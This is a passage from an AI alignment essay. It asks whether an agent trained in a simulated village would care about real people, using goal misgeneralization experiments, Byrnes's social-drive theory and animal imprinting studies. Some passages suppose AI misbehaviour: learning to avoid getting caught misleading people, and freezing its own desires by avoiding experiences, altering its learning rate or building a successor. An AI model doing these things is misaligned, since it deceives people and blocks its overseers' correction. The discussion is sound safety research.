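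The makers of the village could use this method for perception. They could show the agent photographs of hospital patients and improve the villagers if it doesn't recognise the patients as people. But whether the agent labels someone in a photograph as a person is only indirect evidence of how much it would give up to help a person.

The evidence makes premise 2 less likely for recognition, because with enough variety, good labels and tests on real people, engineers can often get networks to use features that real people share instead of the simulator's details. The premise remains plausible for an agent that has none of these advantages and grows up in a village where a conspicuous sheen marks everyone who matters.

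An agent could recognise people very well and still fail in the way the argument predicts. Suppose a detector scored how likely things were to be people, and gave villagers 1, the man in the hospital 0.1 and beds 0, like the values in the earlier toy calculation. It could get a perfect mark for average precision, a common measure of detectors, because this depends only on the order of the scores, and every patient would rank above every bed. But an agent that valued these things in proportion to their scores could put recharging its battery before helping the man.

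## When the wrong cue becomes the goal: CoinRun and the maze experiments

Premise 3 is about what a learner pursues, and the best evidence on that comes from agents that learned to play simple video games for reward. During training, two targets in each game occurred together, much as people and the sheen do in the village. The experimenters then separated the targets and observed which one the agent pursued.

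### Competent failure

*Goal misgeneralization* happens when an agent trained on the right reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of it and distinguished it from a loss of capability. A hospital robot that gets stuck in doorways and drops its tray has lost capability, while one that steers around the trolleys and past a man calling for help still has its skills but uses them for something else. Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralization more dangerous, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do far more harm than a clumsy one.

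Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. In one, the agent is heading for some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals. In the other, the agent is a "device" that follows a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does, and p_dev(τ) is the average over many possible rules. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new conditions and, on average,

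p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

They tried this on artificial paths across a small grid. When a path led straight to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. When a path wandered at random until it met a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so the researchers had to judge the video games by eye. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that the definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be to count as little.

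Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions are necessary for the wrong cue to become the goal. The training world must be varied enough for the agent to acquire robust skills, since otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of moves that fail when anything changes. There must also be a proxy, another objective that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for a similar situation, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

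A good simulated village would meet the first condition because its makers want a capable agent, and the sheen would meet the second. Even with both conditions met, the agent could still learn the intended goal, depending on which cues its learning favours.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, and avoids enemies. Its only reward, worth 10, is for touching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels in which the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles and enemies well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

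An agent like this will sometimes touch the coin by accident because it is in the way. To allow for that, the researchers measured how often an agent would hit a coin it couldn't see. Agents that could see the coin missed it less often than this baseline predicted, so they still seem to have been somewhat drawn to it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, and found no such effect. (This is Rohin Shah, not the Shah who studied simplicity bias.) Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, averaged over ten random seeds. The influence of a neglected goal may therefore depend on the agent, and could be very small.

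Langosco and colleagues could easily prevent the error once they knew what to change. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels improved results sharply, and doing so in more levels helped further. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a learner that met a few villagers without the sheen slowly shifted value from the sheen to behaviour. The CoinRun agents had 200 million time steps of training to make a similar shift.

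Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. An agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent went on to collect coins anywhere. They placed coins at intervals of 10 percent of the level's length, so this agent had apparently seen coins in only three horizontal positions. But about two-thirds of its training levels would have had a coin short of the end, far more than 2 percent.

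Small variations don't always work so well. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved it, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner. Somewhat to their surprise, the agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. By analogy, slightly varying the strength of the villagers' sheen might achieve little, but including a few villagers with no sheen could help a lot.

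Variety in general isn't enough either. The CoinRun levels differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the agents still learned to ignore the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports the same kind of failure in grid-world agents trained with domain randomization, which varies the training world so the learner can't depend on any one setting.

### What the critic valued

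The CoinRun agent was an actor-critic system, so Langosco and colleagues could examine the critic's estimates of value separately from the agent's behaviour. The critic is the closest thing in these experiments to the village agent's value function. They gave the critic 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

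The researchers also mapped which pixels most influenced the critic's value estimate. The end wall appeared to matter more than the coin. They concede that the coin might still matter somewhat, but the critic had learned to assign much more value to the coin's usual surroundings than to the coin.

The actor had learned a different proxy from the critic, although the two had trained together on the same reward and shared the layers that process the picture. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could run through it. An actor pursuing what the critic valued should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall.

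In training, every successful run ended at the coin, so the actor never had to learn where to stop. PPO, the algorithm that trained the agent, uses the critic to improve the actor during training, but the finished actor chooses its moves without the critic.

The village agent's value function would keep rating plans as they came up, so a misplaced value would affect behaviour more directly. But the agent might also have habits that bypass the value function. Its makers could then find that the value function gave people the right value and still see the agent roll past the man in the corridor. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor can pursue the wrong goal even if its critic has learned the true value function.

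The critic's forecast of reward isn't caring by itself, but neither is the village agent's value function. That function is also a learned estimate, and it amounts to caring only because the agent uses it to choose. The more serious problem with the analogy is that the CoinRun agent may have had no concept of a coin.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a better-trained agent for help when it was uncertain. It asked most often at the far right wall, apparently after the level had failed to end, and rarely when it reached the coin. To find out why, they trained two programs, on levels with misplaced coins, to decide when the agent should ask. The program that received the raw image asked for help 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that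 received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably didn't represent the coin.

If that's right, the CoinRun agent is a poor analogy for an agent that knows the man is in pain and doesn't care. The CoinRun agent had no need to tell coins from scenery, because running right always brought the reward during training. The village agent would need a detailed model of people to function at all. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that a reward-trained agent can pursue the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that an agent with a good concept of the right thing would do so.

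### Yellow lines and colour channels

The coin's position is also a pattern in the level layout, not in the rendering. The village equivalent would be something like all the villagers living east of the river. A second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the sheen because both cues were visual. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random place in the maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

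Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each scene at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, they found that the shrinking made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. They therefore call the original evidence that the agent prefers the gem relatively weak. The shrinking, which a person watching the full-size game wouldn't notice, helped determine which object the agent could go for.

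The researchers built a simpler version with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents in it. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to find a yellow line. They differed only in their random seed, the number that determined their starting weights and training levels. Most strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem. The agents mostly remained good at getting through the maze.

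The explanation seems to be how computers store colour. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either one, and training doesn't favour either. On a black background, an agent that relies on the green grid can see a yellow gem but not a red line, so it could appear to prefer yellow just because it can't see red.

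To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek compared each agent's choices between a green and a red line with its choices between the gem and the red line. The first preference accounted for 56 percent of the variation in the second, which is substantial, but other causes may also have contributed. When they trained agents on a red line, which was visible in only one grid, they expected no such ambiguity. But when these agents chose between a yellow line and a red gem, roughly half went for each, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

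Colour channels are much closer to a skin shader than a coin's position is, because they are part of how the simulator presents an object to the agent. The random seed's effect is also a problem for Cannell's main plan, because retraining the same design outside the simbox could produce an agent with a different preference. Some of these differences are rare. Of the 512 agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Cannell would run many agents, which should help reveal such outliers, but only if the simbox contains situations where they would choose differently from the others.

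The colour-channel result is good evidence that an arbitrary detail of the picture can change what an agent pursues. But an agent that can't see the red line hasn't chosen the gem over it, so the result doesn't show that the agent would still pursue the wrong object if it could recognise both.

### Reflexes, goals and mixtures

Such agents may not have goals at all. A rule such as "go right and jump over whatever is in the way" explains most of what the CoinRun agent does. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by defining goals through behaviour, so under their definition an agent can have a goal without representing it internally or desiring it. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments don't show an agent searching internally for ways to achieve an objective.

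The difference matters because a habit is easier to block than a plan. A wall would stop an agent that only has a habit of running right, but an agent that planned to reach the right-hand end might look for a ladder. The village agent would plan, so it could pursue any wrong value it learned with much more skill than the CoinRun agent had.

In another game by Langosco and colleagues, an agent came even closer to valuing a detail of the simulator. It earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys in the corner of the screen, which were part of the user interface and only showed the keys it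 already had. This may have been a simple reflex to anything shaped like a key, but it kept the agent from the chests.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) offer better evidence that small agents can have something like preferences. They trained 108 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black diamond, in mazes. Some learned one target, and others learned two in succession. Each agent then chose between every pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, in 100 mazes per pair.

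Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that an agent prefers A to B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. The scores then correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. An agent that had learned only to respond to its training target, with no settled response to anything else, would be unlikely to choose so predictably.

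The agents also valued several features at once. An agent trained on a red cross might place some value on crosses of other colours and on other red objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of the result with the yellow gem. So the preference for colour found in 2022 does not hold for such agents in general, and the disappearing lines may have contributed to it.

Brown and Young explain the preferences with a model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features. Training on one object raises the value of another according to how much the two have in common, with more salient features counting for more. In the simplest case, the training object has two features, one with salience 1 and one with salience k. A new object with only the first feature gets 1/(1 + k²) of the training object's value, which is the same formula as in the toy calculation for the man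 in the hospital. The fitted model is more complicated because training on one feature can change the value of others. It did better than the alternatives they tried, and it predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages even though they had fitted it only to agents trained in one.

This gives some support for treating the village agent's mistake as a matter of degree, though the networks were small and all of one design, and each training sequence used only one random seed. Shah and colleagues found a similar mixture in a game with apples, monsters and protective shields. They trained an agent on short games in which monsters were nearly always present, then tested it on longer ones. After the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long games, but it still ate some.

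A mixture of values is better for the man than a complete mistake, but later training might not remove the unwanted part. In Brown and Young's experiments, agents still placed some value on features of the first target after training on a second target that lacked them. The same thing happens in the earlier arithmetic. Suppose the agent leaves the village with a weight of 0.1 on behaviour and 0.3 on the sheen, then learns to value real patients at 1. The weight on behaviour rises to 1, but the weight on the sheen stays at 0.3 because the patients have none. A villager with a sheen of size 3 would now be worth 1.9 to the agent, nearly twice as much as a patient.

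### Larger agents

Researchers designed most of these games to produce the failure, so the results are little evidence of how common it is. Shah and colleagues also describe a case that arose without such design, in a three-dimensional world where an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot that visited the spheres in that order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that bot too and kept receiving penalties. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its own past rewards.

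The anti-expert case is a little more like the village because the agent had learned to follow another character, a bot. It was also trained separately to predict the bot's position, which may have encouraged it to rely on the bot.

Recent tests on much larger models mostly involve robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many researchers test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that models with success rates above 90 percent on the standard tasks often failed completely when objects had been moved. The arms reached for the old locations and closed their grippers on nothing when the object was gone. On one set of tasks with moved objects, the best of the three models, π0.5, succeeded 38 percent of the time, and the other two never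 succeeded. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), models told to fetch a different object nearly always fetched the original one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to rote memory of scenes and movements. If so, the training wasn't varied enough to meet the first condition for goal misgeneralization, and the failures are closer to a loss of capability. More varied training does seem to help. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a model trained with every object at a random position and orientation, which removes the link between an object's identity and its location. The model's performance fell far more slowly than π0.5's as objects moved further from their usual places.

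Memory alone can't explain π0.5's mistakes, because the model can locate an object and still reach for the wrong place. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked which parts of the image the model connected with the object's name. When they moved the object, the connection moved with it, but the arm usually went to the old place. They then looked at two routes by which an instruction can affect the arm. One goes through the image, where the model can find the named object, and the other directly from the words to the movement.

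With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. When the object was in its usual place, the arm reached it in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked. So the model used the image, but a learned association between the instruction and the object's old place usually outweighed it.

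This is closer than CoinRun to what premise 3 requires, because π0.5 had information about the right target and still pursued the wrong one. But π0.5 learned by imitating demonstrations rather than from reward, and it has no critic whose values could be wrong. A more direct test would take a reward-trained agent that can reliably tell people from mannequins and make it choose between helping a person who lacks the sheen and helping a mannequin that has it.

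## Where care for people attaches, and what real-world experience does to it

The game-playing agents earned reward for reaching coins, cheese and coloured lines, and nothing in their reward functions resembled a social instinct. The village agent would have social drives and would keep learning in the hospital. Premise 4 is false if those drives steer its care towards the right features, and premise 5 is false if its experience with patients corrects a mistake before the mistake does serious harm. Nobody has built such an agent, so the arguments on both sides are mostly theoretical.

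### From a face detector to care

A learner that starts from random numbers has no concept of a person at first, so nobody can connect that concept to a reward in advance. When the concept forms, it could be anywhere among billions of connections. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem for social instincts. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he suggests how the brain might solve it.

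On his account, the brainstem has rough *innate detectors* that detect the presence of a person by cues such as face or voice. When one fires, a second circuit learns which current thoughts and perceptions go with it. When none is firing, the second circuit stops learning but still applies what it has learned, so it can respond to somebody who isn't there, such as the writer of a letter.

The second circuit's response switches on what Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). The flag briefly and involuntarily turns attention away from the brain's own bodily sensations. If the cortex represents a feeling at that moment, the Steering Subsystem treats it as the other person's. A friend's pain then produces negative reward, and their pleasure positive reward. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like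 social drives* (2026).

Finally, the reward changes what the learner wants. Somebody who tries a new activity and enjoys it will want to do it again, whereas hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala creates no new desire. In the village, the ideas that are active when the old woman smiles gain value the way an enjoyable activity does, and they might include "neighbour", "relieved" and "shiny face".

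The sheen could affect this process in two ways. The second circuit could learn to rely on it, since it is present whenever a villager's face triggers the innate detectors. The man in the hospital, who has no sheen, would then switch on the flag only while the agent could see his face or hear his voice. The agent might comfort him at the bedside and forget him after returning to the corridor. The sheen could also gain value directly, as in the earlier toy calculation.

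Byrnes offers all this as a hypothesis. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, he says he is only indicating the kinds of algorithms researchers should look for.

### Would social drives favour the right features?

Sympathy Reward has an advantage over the coin because the reward changes with a villager's feelings while the sheen stays the same. Suppose the reward is 1 for her joy and −1 for her pain, and both are equally common. The sheen then doesn't help predict the reward, so a learner that simply adds up cues will give it no weight. The agent has to pay attention to feelings, which the man in the hospital also has.

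The agent can still use the sheen to decide whose feelings count. If the village has goats, and the agent gets no reward for caring about a goat's pain, it has to learn why a neighbour's pain is different. The rule "only shiny creatures matter" would fit all its experience. The agent would have much less reason to learn this rule in a village where it was rewarded for sympathy towards every creature that suffers.

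Human sympathy reaches well beyond the cues that started it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being that offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of billions of happy aliens. They are too far away for anyone to see or hear. They have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so they wouldn't set off his innate detectors even if he met them. He would refuse because he finds the thought of their suffering unpleasant. If humans can learn compassion from faces and voices and then extend it to faceless aliens, an agent from the village might extend its compassion to a man without a sheen.

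But people don't extend it reliably. A reader of the same essay points out in a comment that humans have mostly felt no compassion for suffering right in front of them, citing slavery and meat-eating. Byrnes notes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that people and cultures differ over whether the feelings of flies matter. Some people think of bees as automatons until their friends start caring about bees. He also speculates that adults in the Near East responded to realistic statues as if they were alive until sometime between about 1300 and 800 BC. If he is right, the same innate detectors can support very different ideas of whose feelings matter.

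Byrnes also doubts that the desires we want an AI to have are simpler for it to learn than the alternatives. In his example of honesty, both "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" require a model of what the other person believes. He is fairly sure that an AI would learn the "don't get caught" version first, because getting caught immediately affects how the other person behaves. This is much like the preference for available cues in image networks, except that the learner here understands people.

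Picking the concept by hand doesn't avoid the problem. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers finding the concept of human flourishing inside an AI and giving that concept a strong positive value. He asks how anyone would know they had found the concept of flourishing and not, say, the concept of a person saying the words "human flourishing". The village's makers would have the same trouble telling the agent's concept of a neighbour from its concept of a neighbour's face.

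### Cannell's proxy matching

In Cannell's correlation-guided proxy matching, a crude innate circuit connects to whichever learned circuit best matches its own activity. *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* places this step early, while the agent is young and its learned circuits are still simple. The learned circuit then keeps improving, and the innate drive benefits from everything it learns. Cannell suggests that lust, fear and love all attach to their objects in this way.

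Cannell gives no formula for the match, so this example uses an ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 for two circuits that always fire together and 0 for two that are unrelated. Out of 1,000 moments in a young agent's life, a villager is nearby in 300, and her face is visible in 200 of those. The innate face detector fires in 180 of the 200 and at no other time.

One learned circuit responds to people and is active in all 300 moments. Another responds to the sheen and is active only in the 200 moments when a face is visible. The face detector has a correlation of 0.72 with the person circuit and 0.94 with the sheen circuit, so it connects to the sheen circuit. The person circuit has the lower correlation because it tracks people more accurately than the face detector does, staying active when the villager turns her back and her face is hidden.

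Suppose the AI also has an innate voice detector that fires in 80 of the 100 moments when a villager is nearby with her face hidden. The combined signal from both detectors then has a correlation of 0.91 with the person circuit and 0.73 with the sheen circuit, so it connects to the person circuit. Having detectors for different senses, as Byrnes thinks humans do, therefore protects against an artifact that affects only one sense. It wouldn't help if the villagers' voices also had an artifact and a learned circuit responded to either that or the sheen.

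A wrong match would be hard to notice. As the agent grew up, the circuit its care had attached to would get better at detecting the sheen, and in the village this would look like growing concern for people.

### Two errors that look alike in the village

An agent can leave the village with either of two faults. With a *misplaced value*, its reward function responds properly to real people, but its value function has given most of the credit to the sheen. With a *mistuned detector*, the reward function itself responds to simulated people and not to real ones, perhaps because engineers adjusted its smile detector until it worked well in simulation, or built in a circuit taken from an earlier simulated agent.

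Both agents would be kind to villagers. In the hospital, they would behave almost as opposites.

The agent with the misplaced value at first rolls past the man because, as in the earlier example, it values helping him at 0.1 and recharging its battery at 0.3. But if it does help him, perhaps because a nurse orders it to, he smiles, and its reward function registers the smile. The reward is much larger than the agent expected, so it raises its estimate of the value of helping patients.

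The agent with the mistuned detector may behave well at first. Suppose its value function learned to rely on speech, plans and pain, all of which the man shares with the villagers. It values helping him at 1 and goes to him at once. He smiles, but the smile doesn't register in its reward function. The agent gets less reward than it expected, so it lowers its estimate of the value of helping him.

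The learning rule given at the start shows how fast this could happen. Suppose each agent helps one patient after another, and α is 0.1. The first agent gets a reward of 1 each time it helps, the second gets no reward, and nothing else of value follows for either agent.

| Patients helped | Value of helping, misplaced value | Value of helping, mistuned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
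| 3 | 0.34 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 24 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

A slower learner would show the same pattern over more patients. A short trial would favour the wrong agent. After six patients, the two agents would give up about the same amount to help someone. After twelve, the agent that was very attentive on its first day would choose recharging its battery over helping.

An agent can also have both faults. If it values the sheen and its detector depends on the sheen, it would neglect the man from the start and would learn nothing even if it did help him.

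### What could prevent the repair

The table assumes that both agents keep helping patients regardless of what they prefer. Left to itself, the agent with the misplaced value would always choose its battery over the man. It would never find out that helping him was rewarding, so its estimate would stay at 0.1. Helping three patients on a nurse's orders would raise the estimate above 0.3, and the agent would then choose to help without being told. Correcting the value might therefore require some supervision at the start, but only a little.

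The reward function might also teach the agent to stay away from people in pain. If it penalises cries of pain in a hospital, the agent can stop the penalty by helping a patient or by rolling out of earshot. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes how people constantly decide, without quite noticing, whether to empathise with someone or shut him out, largely according to which feels better. Similarly, an agent whose drives worked perfectly could learn not to think of patients as people because thinking of them that way is unpleasant.

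Exposure doesn't always correct a learned reaction, either. Someone terrified of spiders can meet thousands of harmless ones and stay terrified. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains this by supposing that the learned prediction of fear can set off the fear by itself. The fear then seems to confirm the prediction, so nothing in the brain corrects it. People can often get over such fears, but it may take carefully designed exposure. If real faces made the village agent uneasy because they lacked the sheen, its unease might also last, even though the patients were smiling at it.

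### What could slow the loss

The agent with the mistuned detector might keep some of its concern for people. If its smile detector failed on real faces but its voice detector worked, helping might earn half the usual reward. Its estimate would then settle at 0.5 instead of 0, and it would still put patients before its battery.

An agent might also learn to care about people from human culture. The reader who commented on Byrnes's essay argues that people absorb much of their morality from culture and reasoning, first into their world models and then into their values. For example, hardly anyone before the 18th century felt utilitarian concern for strangers by instinct. An agent that had read many books on ethics might likewise come to value patients even if it didn't find their smiles rewarding.

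Byrnes disagrees about how this works in humans. He thinks people absorb a culture because their innate drives make them want to, and that they mainly take on the habits and preferences of people they look up to. If so, culture would do little to shape this agent's values. It could learn as a fact what the nurses believe about kindness, but it would have no particular wish to be like them because its detectors don't respond to nurses.

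### When the caregiver leaves

*Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) describes an experiment in which learned behaviour faded when the reward for it stopped, and shows a way to prevent this. The agents lived in a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. A simulated caregiver gave an agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached the green square, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045.

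The caregiver left after 6,000 rounds. By then an ordinary agent had become good at reaching the green square, but its performance soon fell to zero. Each step still carried a penalty and no longer led to any reward, so staying put was best. Helping a patient also takes time and power, so an agent whose detectors didn't respond to him would have a similar reason to stop helping.

Other agents had an extra network, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call an internal social reward model. While the caregiver was present, this network learned to predict the reward she gave from the agent's situation and action. After she left, it supplied the reward in her place. These agents kept reaching the green square as often as agents whose caregiver had stayed.

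The internal reward also helped agents learn after they moved from grids with one obstacle to grids with five, again without a caregiver. Agents that kept learning from the internal reward did better than those that stopped learning when the caregiver left, and their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of agents that received the caregiver's real reward in the new grids.

In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player succeeded. A boulder blocked that player's way to the green square, and the agent could pick up the boulder and move it. The ordinary agent stopped helping after the caregiver left, while the agent with the internal reward kept moving boulders for the other player in grids it had never seen.

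When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the extra network on a twelfth of the data, the internal reward was imperfect, and agents that learned from it received more and more internal reward while reaching the green square less often. One agent moved in loops that the network happened to score highly.

This is direct evidence about small networks in very simple worlds, but only a rough guide to an agent with a world model and plans. It also leaves out the village's main difficulty. The green square looked the same after the caregiver left, so an internal reward that had learned to respond to green worked as well as one that had learned what the caregiver wanted. Testing for an artifact would require changing the square's colour when she left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner cite earlier work in which reward models learned spurious correlations.

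If the internal reward had learned from the sheen, it would preserve that mistake just as it preserved the helping. The village agent might be worse off with this network than without it, since a reward function that responded to real patients could otherwise have corrected the mistake.

### How long a childhood lasts

Byrnes starts from the assumption that innate drives and the real world outweigh childhood in the long run. In a January 2026 revision of his series, he supports this by comparing the AI to a child who grows up and moves to a distant city. Parents can often shape how a child behaves at home, but after some years away, the adult may find that other habits and beliefs suit him better.

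If Byrnes is right, the agent with the misplaced value should eventually recover, but the agent with the mistuned detector will be kind only temporarily. A better childhood wouldn't make its kindness last, because the fault is in the detector, which Byrnes expects to override what the agent learned in childhood.

Byrnes thinks the assumption is too simple even for humans. People who grow up in very different cultures and religions have systematically different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect in childhood can do lasting damage. Perhaps everyone would end up with the culture that suited them best if they had unlimited time to try them all, but nobody does. He expects an AI to take irreversible actions quickly, so it may have less time to learn from experience than a person does. If it needs experience with twenty patients to learn that patients matter, the harm depends on what it does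 to the first few.

An AI might also stop its own desires from changing by avoiding the experiences that would change them. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become someone who craves cigarettes. An AI could stay out of the wards for a similar reason. It could also change its learning rate, build a successor with different learning code, or give itself a way to inspect each change to its desires and undo the ones it disliked.

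An AI that cares about the future has a reason to keep its desires from changing. Byrnes imagines a man who has spent years campaigning to prevent nuclear war and is offered a drug or a meditation course that would leave him at peace with the world as it is. He would refuse, because his campaign would suffer. Byrnes considers this resistance to change a very strong default for AIs but not a certainty. Many people are glad that their desires have changed over the decades, and an AI could have other desires that made it welcome some changes.

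Lock-in would affect the two agents differently, because the one with the misplaced value would lock in its neglect of patients. It may have little motive to do so, though, since learning to value patients would leave its attachment to the sheen as strong as before. It would lose only the time and effort it then spent on patients instead of villagers.

The AI with the mistuned detector has more to protect, because it cares about patients on its first day and could lose that care entirely. If it understood what was happening, it could freeze its desires, and the patients would be better off. But it would have to understand its own learning process well enough to see the problem while it still cared.

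### Updating or freezing

The designers could also decide when the agent's desires stop changing. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that it is dangerous either to stop the updates or to let them continue. If desires keep updating, they match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If they stop, the agent is left with whatever desires it had learned by then. He attributes goal misgeneralization to a failure to update desires, and specification gaming to updates that make them worse.

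The same process that would repair a misplaced value could therefore also damage a good one. At first, the agent learns from real patients' smiles that patients matter. Later, it may discover that a patient on laughing gas smiles more than one whose hip has healed, or that a poster of a smiling face sets off the detector all day. Byrnes expects a learning algorithm to find such errors, even those its designers can't anticipate.

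Freezing the agent's desires avoids this but leaves it with the concept of a person it formed in the village. Its concepts will change as it learns, and some cases will fit only part of a concept. A patient on a ventilator, for example, has a human body but doesn't speak or move. A human who is unsure how to feel about him can think it over, and her social instincts will keep responding to each new thought. Byrnes doesn't know what an AI with frozen desires would do. It might form a preference more or less at random, or it might form a new concept for such patients and attach no value to it.

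No single stopping time would suit both agents in the table. If the designers freeze the agents' desires on release, the one with the misplaced value never learns to help patients. If they wait until each agent has helped 24 patients, the one with the mistuned detector will have stopped caring by then. Byrnes also thinks that stopping all updates after a set time is too crude, and that any pause has to be selective.

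In his account of human sympathy, the circuit that learns to recognise people updates only when an innate detector fires. This should work well for the agent with the misplaced value, because real faces and voices set off its detectors, so the circuit learns from real patients and comes to rely less on the sheen.

With a mistuned detector, the circuit would stop learning in the hospital, which might preserve the agent's concern for patients. If the circuit had learned in the village to respond to speech and plans, it would keep doing so and switching on the flag, and the agent would feel sympathy for the man although none of its innate detectors recognised him. This learned sympathy would supply the missing reward, much as the internal reward did after the caregiver left. But if the circuit had learned to respond to the sheen, nothing in the hospital would correct it.

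So whether care fades depends on how the designers connect the detectors to the rest of the agent. The table describes the simplest arrangement, in which every reward and every missing reward changes the value function. Byrnes's arrangement would protect both good and bad learning.

He has since become less enthusiastic about pausing. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he had overstated its connection with kindness, and that pausing alone leads to things like phobias and risk aversion. His reward depends on whether he believes the faceless aliens are happy, and this protects them. Such a reward would help the village agent if its beliefs about other people's feelings kept improving after it left the village. An agent that had thought of harm as red flashes and limp bodies could learn in the hospital that a man lying very still may be in pain. Its sympathy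 would change with that belief, provided it counted him as someone to sympathise with.

Byrnes still finds both sides of the dilemma unpleasant, but he now leans towards letting the AI's desires update, as human desires do, and relying on its foresight to protect the values that matter to it. This plan requires the innate detectors to work on real people. He thinks engineers could build them with conventional machine learning, and expects that adequate detectors for human speech already exist. Engineers can train such detectors on recordings of real people, whereas the agent acquires its values by itself, so a mistuned detector is easier to avoid than a misplaced value.

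## Animals reared in artificial worlds

Nobody has raised an AI with social drives in a simulator, but researchers have done something similar with birds for decades. A newly hatched chick has innate detectors and a strong drive to stay close to its mother. In a laboratory, the first companion it meets may be a glowing box or a shape on a monitor. These experiments bear on premise 4 by showing what the chick becomes attached to, and on premise 5 by showing whether later companions change that attachment.

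### A box for a mother

Chicks and ducklings learn what their mother looks like soon after hatching, and then stay near her. Biologists call this *filial imprinting*. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews experiments in which the "mother" was a red box or a blue cylinder, lit from inside and slowly rotating. Chicks that spent fifteen minutes with one of these objects preferred it for at least two days.

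Researchers usually measure a chick's preference by giving it a choice of two objects and recording the percentage of its approaches that go to the familiar one. A score of 50 means no preference. In one experiment, chicks first chose between the box and the cylinder, then spent two hours with whichever they had liked less. Their average score for that object rose from 39.8 to 73.0.

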